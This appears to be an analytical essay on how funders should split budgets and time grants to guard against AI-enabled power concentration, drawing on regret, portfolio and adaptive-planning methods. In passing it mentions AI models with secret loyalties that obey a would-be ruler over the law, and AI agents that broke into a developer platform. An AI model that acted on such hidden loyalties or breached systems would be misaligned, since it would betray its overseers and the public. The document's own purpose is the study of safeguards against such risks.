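| Law-following AI | Helps (J): refuses illegal orders, unless it has a secret loyalty | Unknown: may delay a takeover, but obeys rewritten laws | Neutral (J): the process can be entirely legal | Low if the executive can retrain the model (J) |
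| Several government suppliers | Unknown (J): helps only if loyal systems stop disloyal ones | Harms: makes it easier to replace a company that refuses | Neutral (J): does nothing for workers' leverage | Low (J): the executive usually awards the contracts |
| Independent monitoring of dealings | Helps (J): can reveal a company's growing hold on government | Helps: public records exposed the Pentagon dispute, but PRISM stayed secret until a leak | Helps (J): records how companies gain political influence | High (J): needs no permission, though secrecy limits it |

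## When does splitting the money beat a single bet?

Since no safeguard is fully robust, many funders will want to buy several. But if the best grant could use every dollar of the budget equally well, each dollar given to the second-best grant does less good, so a funder needs a reason to split the money. One reason is an opponent who attacks the least defended route, as in the earlier example of two routes. Diminishing returns, large regrets and takeover routes that exist side by side can also justify splitting, but they don't all lead to the same split.

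### Diminishing returns

Suppose loyalty audits help only if a company attempts a takeover, which the funder thinks 70% likely, and divided command over military robots helps only if a government does, which it thinks 30% likely. For the same money, each would do the same amount of good in its own scenario. If a share x of the budget goes to audits:

*expected benefit = 0.7 × f(x) + 0.3 × f(1 − x)*

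Here f converts money into benefit, and the best split depends on its shape:

- With linear returns, f(x) = x, twice the money does twice the good. A dollar is always worth more in audits, so audits get everything.
- With square-root returns, f(x) = √x, it takes four times the money to do twice the good. The funder should move money until the last dollar does equal good in both places, which happens when 0.7/√x = 0.3/√(1 − x). Then x/(1 − x) = (0.7/0.3)² = 49/9, so audits get 49/58, or about 84%.
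- With logarithmic returns, f(x) = log x, each doubling of the money adds the same benefit. The condition becomes 0.7/x = 0.3/(1 − x), and audits get 70%.

Dividing a budget in proportion to the probabilities is right only in the last of these three cases, though it may seem neutral. The logarithm in that case also falls to minus infinity when a safeguard gets no money, which is unrealistic for any real grant.

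In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the large funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), roughly guessed how fast returns diminish for causes such as the risks from advanced AI. He thought that beyond some tens of millions of dollars a year, ten times the money would do only about twice as much good. If that ratio held at every scale, audits would get about 77% of the budget.

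The exact split matters fairly little. With square-root returns, the expected benefit is 0.762 for the 84% split, 0.750 for a 70/30 split, 0.707 for an even split and 0.700 for a single bet on audits. Splitting also limits the loss if the funder's forecast is wrong. If the two scenarios were in fact equally likely, the expected benefit would be 7% below the best possible with the 84% split and 29% below it with the single bet.

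Returns can also rise before they fall. A lawsuit that runs out of money halfway sets no precedent, and it is hard to hire a security engineer half-time. If two projects each need $1 million and achieve nothing with less, a funder who divides $1 million equally between them gets nothing in either scenario. The funder also needs a minimum level of staffing for each area it enters. Karnofsky saw a huge benefit in having one full-time employee on each cause, with one to three others giving informed feedback, and rapidly diminishing returns to staff after that. A foundation with three employees that tries to cover twelve areas will probably judge most of its applications badly. It would do better to choose a few areas, fund each above the minimum that works, and only then decide how to divide the money among them.

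### Minimax regret with a divisible budget

Minimax regret can favour a split even when returns are linear. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, introduces the idea with x-pox, an invented disease that kills everyone who catches it. Everybody in a community is infected. One of two treatments works, but nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. A health agency that gives everyone the same treatment will save the whole community or lose it. If it gives each treatment to half the people, half the community will certainly survive. Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for either choice.

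He then considers a planner who knows that a familiar programme is worth W, but knows only that a new one is worth somewhere between L and U, with W in between. Suppose a share d goes to the new programme. If the new programme is as good as possible, the planner regrets the money left in the old one, by (1 − d) × (U − W). If it is as bad as possible, the regret is d × (W − L). The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

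*share for the new programme = (U − W) / (U − L)*

Suppose a legal defence fund for whistleblowers would remove 3 points of risk if it received the whole budget, and a new audit laboratory would remove between 1 and 7. A funder who wanted to minimise the largest possible regret would give the laboratory (7 − 3)/(7 − 1), or two thirds, of the budget. The largest regret would then be 1.3 points, compared with 2 if the laboratory received everything and 4 if the fund did. A funder who maximised expected value and thought 1 and 7 equally likely would value the laboratory at 4 points and give it everything.

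Splitting also produces evidence. In another of Manski's examples, a school district knows that pupils now complete an average of 2.7 grades of high school, but knows only that the average under a new preparatory programme would be between 0 and 4. The rule first assigns 32.5% of pupils to the programme, then raises the share to 40%, 50%, 70% and finally 100% as results arrive. A funder could learn in the same way whether auditors find loyalties that researchers have planted in an AI model as a test, but not whether the auditors would stop a coup.

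Manski's planner can usually give different people different treatments. But a single x-pox patient can't take half of each treatment, and the world will go through the transition to advanced AI only once. Manski notes a similar limit in climate policy, where governments could impose different rules on different firms but everyone would share the resulting climate. A funder can still use his formula, provided half a grant does about half as much good. Minimax regret also doesn't always recommend a mixture. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) summarises existing results showing that, when a planner has only partial knowledge of how well treatments work, the rule may pick one treatment or divide people between them.

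The four grants in the original table show why a funder should look for a better option before settling for a hedge. Oversight of AI companies (A) has a largest regret of 13, and limits on government (B) one of 11. If these were the only choices and a share x went to A, the regrets would be:

- Company-led scenario: 11(1 − x)
- Government-led scenario: 13x

They are equal when x = 11/24, or about 46%, which cuts the largest regret to about 6. But putting all the money into AI tools for legislatures, courts and the press (C) has a largest regret of 5, and no mixture of the four grants gets below that.

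The hedge compares even less well on payoffs. It would remove about 4 points of risk in the company-led scenario, 3 in the government-led one and 1 in the gradual one, while C would remove 5, 4 and 2. Because C does better in all three scenarios, even a funder who dislikes minimax regret should prefer it. The hedge does badly because its two grants, A and B, partly undo each other. It would do better if they complemented each other, as in one version of the earlier pairing. It would also do very slightly better than C on minimax regret if C removed one point less risk in each takeover scenario. Hedging between opposed safeguards is therefore most useful when no available option works reasonably well against both threats.

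### Several routes at once

So far, exactly one scenario occurs. But a company's leaders and a president could each attempt a takeover in the same decade. If each has an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

*1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36%*

Suppose there are two independent routes to power concentration, each with a 20% chance, and a funder can afford two grants that each halve the chance on one route. Spending one grant on each route leaves a total risk of 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%. Spending both on the same route cuts its chance to 5% and leaves a total risk of 1 − 0.95 × 0.8 = 24%, which is 5 percentage points higher.

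Most of that advantage comes from diminishing returns, because the first grant to a route cuts its risk by 10 percentage points and the second by only 5. If every grant cut the risk by 10 points, two grants on one route would eliminate that route and leave an overall risk of 20%, compared with 19% for the split. So having two routes is, by itself, a weak reason to divide the money.

Splitting the money can be worse when one route is more dangerous than the other. With chances of 30% and 5%, halving both leaves a total risk of about 17%, while halving the larger one twice leaves about 12%. When each grant halves the risk from one route, both grants should go to the same route if it started out more than twice as dangerous as the other.

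The answer also depends on whether the dangers are alternative routes or steps on the same route. In Davidson's two-step coup, each step has a 40% chance, so the total risk is 16%. If each grant halved the chance of one step, two grants would cut the total to 4% whether they went to the same step or to different ones. But if each grant removed a fixed 20 percentage points, two grants on one step would make the coup impossible, while one on each would leave a 4% risk. When every step is necessary, a funder should look for the cheapest one to block.

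Longview Philanthropy lists replaced staff, exclusive access to the strongest AI and loyal models as mechanisms that could concentrate power. A funder could read them as three separate routes. If each independently had a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 49%, and halving each route's chance would cut that to 27%. A would-be dictator might instead need all three together, in which case blocking any one would be enough. Longview doesn't say which reading is right, and it probably varies from plot to plot. Threat modelling that showed which reading fits the most likely plots would help a funder decide whether to spread its money or concentrate it.

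### What carries over from financial portfolios

The economist Harry Markowitz founded modern portfolio theory in 1952. In his theory, an investor wants a high average return and a low variance, and can reduce the variance by holding assets whose returns don't move together. If two shares each have a standard deviation of 20% and their returns are unrelated, a portfolio split equally between them has a standard deviation of about 14%. If the shares also have the same average return, splitting the money reduces the risk without lowering the average return.

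Investors value this safety because losing their savings would usually hurt them more than doubling their savings would help. Karnofsky points out that a philanthropist who does no good in some year suffers nothing comparable to bankruptcy. The risk that matters is the world's, and donors can increase it by making their own results steadier, as the earlier case of two cautious donors showed.

Correlation between grants still matters when one success is enough. Suppose two research teams each have a 30% chance of inventing a reliable test for secret loyalties, and a second test would add nothing to the first. If both teams depend on the same untested idea, they succeed or fail together, and the chance of getting a test is 30%. If their ideas are unrelated, the chance is 51%. If their ideas rest on contradictory theories, so that at most one can work, it is 60%. A funder choosing a second team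 should therefore ask what would make the first one fail, and may prefer a slightly weaker team that could still succeed in that case. This holds even if the funder is indifferent to variance, because the extra chance of a working test raises expected value.

Grants can also change one another's results, as oversight and limits on government did in the earlier pairing, whereas buying a few bonds doesn't make an investor's shares less profitable. Markowitz's method doesn't account for this if the analyst enters each grant's payoff as if it were the only grant. Even when the grants' effects simply add, the method can make opposed grants look too attractive. Suppose the company-led and government-led scenarios are equally likely and the gradual one is impossible. With 42% of the money in A and 58% in B, the payoff is 3.6 points in both scenarios, so the variance is zero. C has a little variance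 because it pays 5 points in one scenario and 4 in the other, but it pays more than the mix in both.

A funder of safeguards lacks the decades of price data that stock analysts use to estimate how returns move together, so any table of correlations between its grants would consist of guesses. It would be more honest, and nearly as useful, to list the ways several grants could fail together. For example, several audit projects might all depend on companies granting access, and several legal projects might all depend on the executive obeying the courts.

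### Small donors and dominant funders

The whole field's portfolio should be balanced, but a single donor's may be very lopsided. Donors benefit just as much when someone else's grant removes a risk, whereas investors can't rely on their neighbours' diversified savings in retirement.

Suppose the field already spends $9.5 million a year on safeguards against companies and $0.5 million on safeguards against governments. With the 70/30 probabilities and square-root returns used earlier, the next dollar does almost twice as much good on the government side. A donor with $100,000 should therefore spend all of it there, even if they think a company takeover is more than twice as likely as a government one. The same is true for any donor with up to about $1.2 million, while a larger donor should divide its money between the two.

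The largest gap is where another dollar would do the most good, which may not be where funding is lowest. Other funders may have avoided a safeguard because it doesn't work. Small donors can also overfill a gap if they all respond to it at once. Thirty donors with $100,000 each would raise spending against government takeovers to $3.5 million, when the ideal for a field of that size would be about $2 million. They could avoid this by giving through a common fund, or at least telling one another their plans.

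Karnofsky similarly recommends that large funders spread their money across very different causes if they could transform several of them, but he doesn't recommend this to someone giving $100 or even $100,000 a year. A donor's size also matters for practical reasons. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, says that other funders should ideally support projects costing less than $200,000 a year. Small donors can fund some of these projects. The applicant on Manifund who wants $94,000 to model threats, for example, is asking for about as much as one such donor could give.

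A dominant funder can't count on others to cover what it neglects. If it supplies nine tenths of the field's money, its portfolio is nearly the field's, so it should aim for roughly the split that would be best for the field. Coefficient Giving has moved in this direction with its staff time, giving up the open call partly so that more of its people could look for critical gaps and fill them. The Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay reports that the organisation recently passed $1 billion in annual giving across all its causes and expects to grow by half in each of two years.

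Spreading a dominant funder's money across areas doesn't protect the field from that funder's mistakes. If its staff wrongly believe that auditors can detect secret loyalties, they may make the same error in a dozen grants. To reduce this risk, the funder could give part of its budget to independent grantmakers who disagree with it and let them spend the money without its approval. The drawback is that they would sometimes fund projects the funder's own staff consider poor.

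### Worldview diversification

Worldview diversification is Open Philanthropy's name for dividing money between incompatible views of how to do good. Karnofsky defines a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour one kind of giving. He compares charities that prevent malaria with campaigns to free hens from cages. At his 2016 estimates, $100 bought about one year of human life, while one cent bought the equivalent of a year of a hen's life. Someone who values the two equally should think the hen campaigns are about 10,000 times as effective, while someone who thinks hens have no morally relevant suffering should think the campaigns are worthless. The true ratio is unlikely to fall in the narrow range where both are good uses of money, which is an argument for funding only the one that looks better.

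Karnofsky's answer rests largely on diminishing returns. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a standard sum does 5 units of good under the best and 1 under each of the others. Spreading ten standard sums evenly does 5 + 9 = 14 units. If ten times the money does only twice the good, spending all ten sums on the best does 10. If that ratio held at every scale, giving slightly over half the money to the best worldview and splitting the rest evenly would do 15.7. But if the best worldview were 100 times as good as each of the others, concentrating on it would do 200 units and the even spread only 109. Karnofsky accepts that the argument fails when one option is better by orders of magnitude.

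He also makes an argument about fairness. If people with different values had to decide together how to use their money before knowing who would be rich, they might agree that whoever ended up with most of it should fund everybody's favourite causes up to the point of diminishing returns. The rich person would achieve perhaps half as much by their own standards, but everyone else would gain enormously.

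Working on several causes also builds expertise that a funder can use if it changes its mind. Smith (2026) gives an example in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. When AI agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Redwood Research was one of the two main outside organisations OpenAI called on. Coefficient Giving had helped to start Redwood and still funds it. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, was a bit sceptical of the focus on AI when he joined to research global health. This is a single success picked out with hindsight, and most long shots don't succeed like this. Still, Coefficient Giving hasn't abandoned the approach. In the newsletter that announced its new name, Jeremy Klemin listed worldview diversification among the concepts essential to its grantmaking.

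Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, objects to giving each area a fixed amount every year. Suppose a funder does this with safeguards against companies and against governments. In the first year, another $100,000 would remove 1 point of company risk or 3 points of government risk. In the second year, the available projects have changed, and the same amount would remove 3 points of company risk or 1 of government risk. Moving $100,000 from company to government safeguards in the first year, and from government to company safeguards in the second, would remove 2 more points of each risk over the two years, but the fixed budgets prevent this.

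Sempere acknowledges that letting the areas trade money would fix this, but he dislikes that solution because the exchange rate would depend on who negotiated best. He would rather have the funder estimate how much it values progress in each area, then divide the money so that the last dollar is equally valuable in each. He admits that such estimates are still very rudimentary for speculative causes. A funder whose values really conflict may have no exchange rate to estimate, in which case a negotiated rate might be the best it can get.

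His objection is harder to answer within a single field. People who fear companies and people who fear governments mostly want the same thing, a lower chance of concentrated power, and they can measure both kinds of grant by how much they lower that chance. They disagree about probabilities and payoffs. A funder should therefore adjust how it divides the money as opportunities change instead of reserving a fixed budget for each scenario. Worldview diversification suits Hadshar's split over values better, because more evidence might never settle how bad a broad oligarchy is compared with a lone dictator.

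### Two real programmes

In its 2026 request for proposals, which closed on 2 July, Longview Philanthropy said it wanted to "support work across a wide portfolio" and listed twelve priority areas. It expected typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year for 6 to 18 months, with larger renewals possible. One such grant in every area would cost between $1.2 million and $24 million a year. Longview also offered individuals funding, usually for about three months, to move into the field.

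The Future of Life Institute's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration* describes an earlier programme of up to $4 million and nine of the projects it funded. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, took applications in two rounds in 2024 and made 13 awards. These would average about $308,000 if the institute spent the full amount. It feared both governments with total surveillance and AI corporations more powerful than elected governments.

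The table groups Longview's areas and those nine projects by the scenario in which each would help most. The grouping is a judgement, because many would help in more than one scenario.

| Scenario | Longview's priority areas | Future of Life Institute projects |
|---|---|---|
| Company-led | Secret loyalties and AI integrity | Two journalism projects on AI developers' influence; guidance on national security in antitrust cases; safeguards for open models that users can't easily remove; a system that lets publishers control and charge for their data |
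| Government-led | Oversight of government AI; autonomous weapons; mass surveillance; computing capacity in democracies | An index of authoritarian risk from AI; a review of surveillance laws |
| Both takeover scenarios | Company policies, including limits on what they supply to governments; law-following AI | None |
| Gradual | Political economy | None |
| All three | Foundational research; monitoring; AI tools for citizens; field-building | Forecasts of how power could become locked in; tests of defences against AI manipulation |

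Longview has four areas aimed mainly at governments and one aimed mainly at companies, while the Future of Life Institute describes five projects aimed mainly at companies and two at governments. Together the two programmes hedge better than either does alone, though it isn't clear that anybody planned this. Neither seems to do much about the gradual scenario. The institute's call invited proposals on redistributing income, but none of the nine projects is mainly about that. The data project comes closest, since it would pay publishers whenever an AI system used their material.

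Other foundations may partly fill that gap. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (May 2026) lists several awards of $500,000, including grants to the Center for Democracy and Technology for civil liberties work and to the Distributed AI Research Institute for building community power over AI. These organisations mostly don't describe their work as preventing extreme power concentration, so a donor who counted only specialist organisations would underestimate how much is being spent.

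Longview's list of areas doesn't show how it divides its money among them. Suppose it made two grants of $2 million each for work on secret loyalties and one of $100,000 in each of the four areas aimed mainly at governments. It would have spent ten times as much on the company side, despite covering more areas on the government side. The list isn't in order of priority, and as of 26 November 2026 Longview's page for the programme named no recipients. Longview doesn't appear to have announced any elsewhere, so outsiders can't yet tell which scenarios its money covers.

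An open call also lets applicants shape the portfolio. Many established scholars study surveillance law and very few study secret loyalties, so the quality of proposals may reflect the supply of researchers more than the size of the risk. Longview judges each proposal on its theory of change, track record, strategic judgement, risks and cost-effectiveness. Its criteria don't include what a proposal would add to the grants already made, though Longview may well consider that anyway. Rolling evaluation makes it harder to compare early applicants with later ones. Longview could make the balance of its portfolio easier to check by publishing, along with the list of grants, how much it spent against each scenario and which gaps it hoped other donors would fill.

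## Should a funder commit now or wait for clearer signs?

A funder can divide its money between years as well as grants. It could spend everything now, while few other people work on the problem, or keep some back until it is clearer who might concentrate power. How long the funder can wait depends on when advanced AI arrives.

### Planning for many dates

In Forethought's March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative argues against planning around a single date for "transformative AI". He defines this as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median forecast is 2038, and his 80% range is from three to a hundred years away.

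He gives two reasons for such a wide range. Well-informed people disagree a great deal, so anyone with a narrow range has to assume that most of the others are wrong. They also draw on evidence from so many fields that no one person can judge it all. The forecasters' own ranges are wide too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027* who is known for expecting AI early, gives a 28% chance that AI will first match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later. By his estimates, a funder who planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

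In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin 2026), Ord compares uncertainty about when AGI will arrive to living near a volcano that might erupt within a year or in ten. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon. It should also start building earthworks to divert the lava, since it may have time to finish them. Some people instead take "we don't know" as permission to assume whichever date suits them, while others wait for the experts to agree, which may not happen until it is too late to do much.

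Ord uses "hedging" against early AI to mean giving that scenario somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. He thinks governments, universities and civil society do too little of this. He thinks people who already work on AI risk may have gone past hedging and be betting on an early date, but he isn't sure because it is hard to see everything they do.

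If AI comes later, slow work has more time to compound. In 2009 Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. A field that grew by 15% a year would be a third larger after two years but four times as large after ten. Founding organisations, training students and rising through a government all take years to have much effect. Ord reckons a book needs about five years to have real impact. He puts the chance of transformative AI arriving within that time at 1 in 5, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. By the same arithmetic, a five-year grant is worth making if it would do more than 1.25 times as much good as a quick one, provided AI didn't arrive first. In the interview he said the loss could be as high as 50%, in which case the slow grant would have to do twice as much good.

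Ord also acknowledges that quick work has an extra advantage now, because the field is still small and each project adds more. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years should stick with it about half the time. He thinks individuals needn't hedge as long as somebody covers each plausible date.

Ord's list of common mistakes includes choosing a plan that minimises regret. He is thinking of people who fear feeling like a "chump" when AI makes their project obsolete. That objection doesn't apply to minimax regret, which isn't about feelings, but Ord wants to maximise expected impact and would presumably reject the rule anyway.

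### The case for focusing on early AI

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied that he agreed with much of the essay but thought most people should still focus on short timelines. He puts about a 25% chance on AI fully automating AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five. That milestone would probably come before Ord's, so the two men disagree less about dates than they appear to from their numbers.

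Greenblatt thinks extra money or effort spent preparing for early AI will make more difference, if that scenario occurs, than the same spent on later AI would in its own scenario. He argues that fewer people are preparing for early AI, that it is riskier, and that it is easier to plan for because less will have changed. He also expects people to think better about a problem that is close and concrete. He believes work aimed at short timelines would still be fairly useful if AI comes later, while work aimed at long timelines tends to help less if AI comes soon.

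The disagreement is therefore mainly about leverage and transfer. Suppose a funder must choose between a grant designed for early AI and one designed for late AI, and let:

- p be the probability that AI comes early
- m be the late grant's benefit if AI comes late, as a multiple of the early grant's benefit if AI comes early
- t be the share of the late grant's benefit that the early grant would still provide if AI came late
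- u be the share of the early grant's benefit that the late grant would still provide if AI came early

The early grant has the higher expected value when:

*p × (1 − u) > (1 − p) × m × (1 − t)*

If p is 30%, m is 1, t is 70% and u is 20%, the left side is 0.24 and the right side is 0.21. The early grant is better even though AI will probably come late, which is a simple case of Greenblatt's argument. If compounding raises m to 3, the right side rises to 0.63 and the late grant is much better. Early AI would then have to be at least 53% likely to justify the early grant.

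Neither Ord nor Greenblatt measures t or u, and they probably vary a lot between safeguards. A whistleblower law passed in case AI arrives early would still exist in 2040 unless repealed, but a plan built around today's leading company and president might be worthless by then. Ord thinks that by 2035 the leading companies could be different, China could be ahead in chips, and high unemployment could have changed what voters will accept. A funder can ask each applicant what would be left of the project if AI arrived ten years later than expected, or after only one year.

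Greenblatt has some sympathy for one counterargument, though he doesn't currently accept it. On this view, a large share of the work should aim to improve the future in ways other than preventing AI takeover, and such work has more leverage on longer timelines. Much work on power concentration would fall into that category.

### Betting on a less likely scenario

A funder that wants to make one concentrated bet should compare the scenarios by:

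*probability × leverage × room for more money*

Room for more money is the amount the funder could spend before the next dollar became much less useful. With invented numbers:

| Scenario | Probability | Leverage (points of risk removed per $1 million) | Room | Expected points removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company-led | 50% | 0.4 | $2 million | 0.4 |
| Government-led | 30% | 1.0 | $3 million | 0.9 |
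| Gradual | 20% | 0.6 | $10 million | 1.2 |

A funder with $10 million and enough staff for only one area should choose the gradual scenario, although it is the least likely. A funder with $1 million couldn't fill the room for more funding in any area, so it should compare only probability × leverage. This is 0.20 for the company-led scenario, 0.30 for the government-led one and 0.12 for the gradual one, so the smaller funder should prepare for a government takeover, even though a company-led one is likelier. Because of diminishing returns, the larger funder could remove 1.9 points if it had staff for all three areas, by filling the room in the two takeover scenarios and spending the remaining $5 million on the gradual one.

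The four grants' payoffs in the original table already include leverage, because they measure how many points each grant would remove if a scenario occurred. Multiplying them by leverage would count it twice.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares leverage at three possible dates for the full automation of AI research (2027, 2035 and 2045), leaving aside how likely each date is. For reducing the risk of AI itself taking over, it suggests that experts who can start immediately should focus on early dates, and funders on dates nearer 2035, because large sums take time to spend well. For work such as preventing AI-enabled coups, it tentatively favours 2045, because stopping a coup does little good if AI takes over anyway, and it predicts that AI takeover is less likely on longer timelines.

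The note's own guesses cast some doubt on that last recommendation. One of its two authors gives the US an 85% chance of a decisive lead if AI arrives in 2027 and a 35% chance if it arrives in 2045. If the US does gain that lead, the same author puts the risk of a coup there at 22% for 2027 and 7% for 2045. Multiplying these gives a US coup risk of about 19% for 2027 and 2.5% for 2045. The total risk of extreme power concentration stays at roughly a quarter, because the author thinks China is more likely to lead by 2045 and gives it a 50% chance of extreme concentration if it does. Safeguards for US institutions could therefore remove far more risk if AI comes early, while work that could influence China matters more if it comes late. These guesses are very rough, and the authors say they might easily have ranked the dates differently on another day.

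### What waiting is worth

The original table of four grants can show what a funder gains by waiting. Suppose the company-led scenario has a probability of 0.4 and the other two have 0.3 each. The grants' expected values are 3.1 for oversight of AI companies (A), 2.6 for limits on government (B), 3.8 for AI tools for legislatures, courts and the press (C) and 3.0 for whistleblower protection (D). A funder who commits now should choose C because it has the highest expected value.

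A funder who waited for a perfect signal would choose A before a company-led transition, B before a government-led one and D before a gradual one. If late money worked as well as early money, this would be worth:

*0.4 × 10 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.3 × 3 = 7.6*

If late money kept its full effect, waiting would be worth 7.6, twice the value of funding C now. But late money usually achieves less, because laws take time to pass and auditors take time to train. If it keeps a share k of its effect, waiting is worth 7.6k, which is better than funding C now only if k is more than half.

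Real signals are sometimes wrong. Suppose a signal points to the true scenario 70% of the time and to each of the other two 15% of the time. A funder who followed it would sometimes pay for oversight just before a government takeover. The next table shows how quickly the case for waiting weakens as signals become less accurate.

| Quality of the signal | Value of waiting if late money kept its full effect | Share of its effect that late money must keep |
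|---|---|---|
| Always right | 7.6 | 50% |
| Right 70% of the time | 5.5 | 69% |
| Right 50% of the time | 4.2 | 90% |
| No information | 3.8 | 100% |

The window for action may also close before the signal arrives. If there is a 30% chance of this, and money that misses the window achieves nothing, waiting for a perfect signal is justified only if money spent later, but still in time, is at least 71% as effective as money spent now. For the signal that is right 70% of the time, the threshold is 99%, so any real delay would make waiting a mistake.

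An average can hide this problem, because the window for useful funding closes faster in some scenarios than in others. Suppose late money keeps 20% of its effect against an abrupt company takeover, 70% against a government one and 90% in the gradual scenario. Waiting for a perfect signal is then worth only 3.5 points, less than C's 3.8, even though late money keeps a probability-weighted average of 56% of its effect, which seems enough to justify waiting. This is because the greatest loss is in the company-led scenario, where the best grant would have removed 10 points.

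Investment returns favor waiting. If the money grew by 20% in the meantime and costs didn't rise, the break-even share for a perfect signal would fall from 50% to 42%. But a funder whose endowment is in AI companies shouldn't rely on such growth. Forethought notes that AI stocks are most valuable if AI comes early, and that longer timelines bring a greater risk of a crash or of newer companies overtaking today's leaders. The money might therefore be gone if AI comes late, which is when the funder would have had time to spend it.

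### Dynamic adaptive policy pathways

A funder can also take some steps now and prepare others for later. In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) describe a method for doing this that they developed for water management. They argue that even a fixed plan designed to work in most imagined futures is likely to fail if events turn out differently.

Planners first define success and compare it with what might happen if they did nothing new. They then list possible actions and estimate each one's "sell-by date", when it would stop being good enough, which comes sooner in some scenarios than in others. Next, they join the actions into pathways, replacing each action when it reaches its sell-by date, and pick a few pathways that suit people with different priorities. For each pathway, they prepare responses in case events don't go as expected. The plan states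 what to do immediately, what to prepare so that later options stay open, and what to monitor.

Haasnoot and colleagues tested the method on the lower Rhine in the Netherlands, where the sea could rise by 35 to 85 centimetres by 2100. They defined success as no floods for 100 years, water shortages at most about once a decade, and no damage to nature. They estimated that the current plan would work for about 30 years and that improvements could add about ten. After that, the country could let the level of its largest lake rise with the sea, which would also store more fresh water for droughts, or keep the level steady with much bigger pumps. Planners don't have to choose yet, but they must avoid building anything that would rule out the option they later need. The test used many simplifications and mainly illustrates the method.

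Whistleblower protection also becomes less effective over time, as AI replaces the staff who could report a plot. If each person who knows about a plot has a 2% chance of speaking up, as assumed earlier, at least 35 people must know for the chance of a report to reach 50%. Suppose 100 people at a company would know about a plot to tamper with its best model, and automation halves that number every year. The protection would fall below the 50% standard after about a year and a half. If replacing it with outside audits takes a year, the funder has to start when the number falls to 70, about six months from now. Waiting until it reached 35 would leave a year without adequate protection.

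A signpost is an observable event, named in advance, that triggers a change of plan. Haasnoot and colleagues use "signpost" for the information to track, here the number of people, and "trigger" for the critical value, here 70. Raso, Kwakkel and Timmermans study how trigger values affect the outcome, including whether a plan changes early enough, in *Assessing the capacity of adaptive policy pathways to adapt on time*. The right value depends on both when the current step fails and how long the next one takes.

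Preparation can also make waiting worthwhile. Suppose money spent late normally keeps 40% of its effect, so that waiting for a perfect signal is worth 3.0 points. The funder spends a tenth of its budget on draft laws, trained auditors and agreements with possible grantees, which raises the 40% to 70%. With a perfect signal, the remaining nine tenths are worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 7.6 = 4.8 points, more than C. With the signal that is right 70% of the time, they are worth only 3.5, so the funder should still pay for C now.

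Even then, C needn't be the whole plan. A funder could start with C, a low-regret step that also gives legislators and journalists better tools for noticing a signpost, and keep a prepared reserve for whichever threat becomes clearer. The reserve is easiest to justify once further spending on C starts to do less good.

### Signposts for the three scenarios

A signpost is useful if it is much more likely to appear before one scenario than before the others, and if it appears early enough to act on. Rising investment in AI doesn't meet the first condition, because it could come before any of the three scenarios. The signposts below are suggestions, and their thresholds are judgements that a funder should adjust with its advisers.

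| Scenario | Signpost | Prepared switch |
|---|---|---|
| Company-led | Outside testers find that one company's internal systems are more than a year ahead of every rival's | Pay for independent auditors and for legal work on oversight of that company |
| Company-led | A leading company lets fewer than five people approve changes to its best unreleased model | Press for outside checks on every change |
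| Government-led | The executive takes control of a leading developer without giving courts and legislators access | Fund court challenges and limits on government use |
| Government-led | A military buys AI that must obey the head of state, with no rule that the law comes first | Support legislators drafting that rule |
| Gradual | Labour's share of US output falls by five percentage points within five years | Move the reserve to taxation, redistribution and workers' bargaining power |
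| Gradual | A democratic government gets a quarter of its tax revenue from AI companies | Fund limits on those companies' political influence |

The signposts for the gradual scenario are the easiest to check, because governments publish economic statistics. They are also slow, and a recession could shift labour's share of income for a few years even if AI had no effect. The company-led signposts depend on access that companies may refuse. A sudden refusal to let outside testers in could itself be a signpost, as long as the funder had listed it beforehand.

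Someone planning a coup can also evade a signpost by hiding a contract or keeping six people on the approval list instead of four. Several signposts that rely on different sources of evidence are harder to evade than one. The funder should set lower thresholds for cheap, reversible steps than for expensive ones. For example, it might pay a lawyer to prepare a case after one worrying sign, but wait for two independent signs before moving half of its reserve.

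### When pre-set triggers fail

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a particular action if a particular event occurs. For example, AI companies have promised that if a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, they will put certain protections in place or stop.

Such a commitment can fail, as Anthropic's did. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under its revised policy, effective 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

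A reasonable argument for the change is that if one company pauses while its rivals continue, the world may get the same dangerous systems slightly later from somebody less careful. The new version also still constrains Anthropic to some extent when it is far ahead, which is when a company-led takeover would be most worrying. But a commitment that lapses under competition offers little protection in a close race, and competition was foreseeable when Anthropic made the original promise. Anthropic, which stood to lose from a pause, could also rewrite the rule itself.

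Greenblatt has argued more generally that companies shouldn't, by default, substantially weaken a safety policy just as it begins to apply. Part of the point of publishing a policy is to let outsiders criticise it and press for improvements, and a last-minute change gives them no time to do so. He accepts that a reasonable company might sometimes need to make such a change, but he would want a good explanation.

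A funder's own signposts could fail in the same way. Suppose a funder promises to move $5 million to court challenges if the executive takes over a leading developer. When that happens, the board may fear retaliation, the staff may have grown attached to other projects, and someone will probably argue that the takeover was only partial. The funder could reduce this risk by writing a threshold that an outsider can apply, giving the decision to a panel that doesn't receive its grants, and placing the money with an independent grantmaker in advance.

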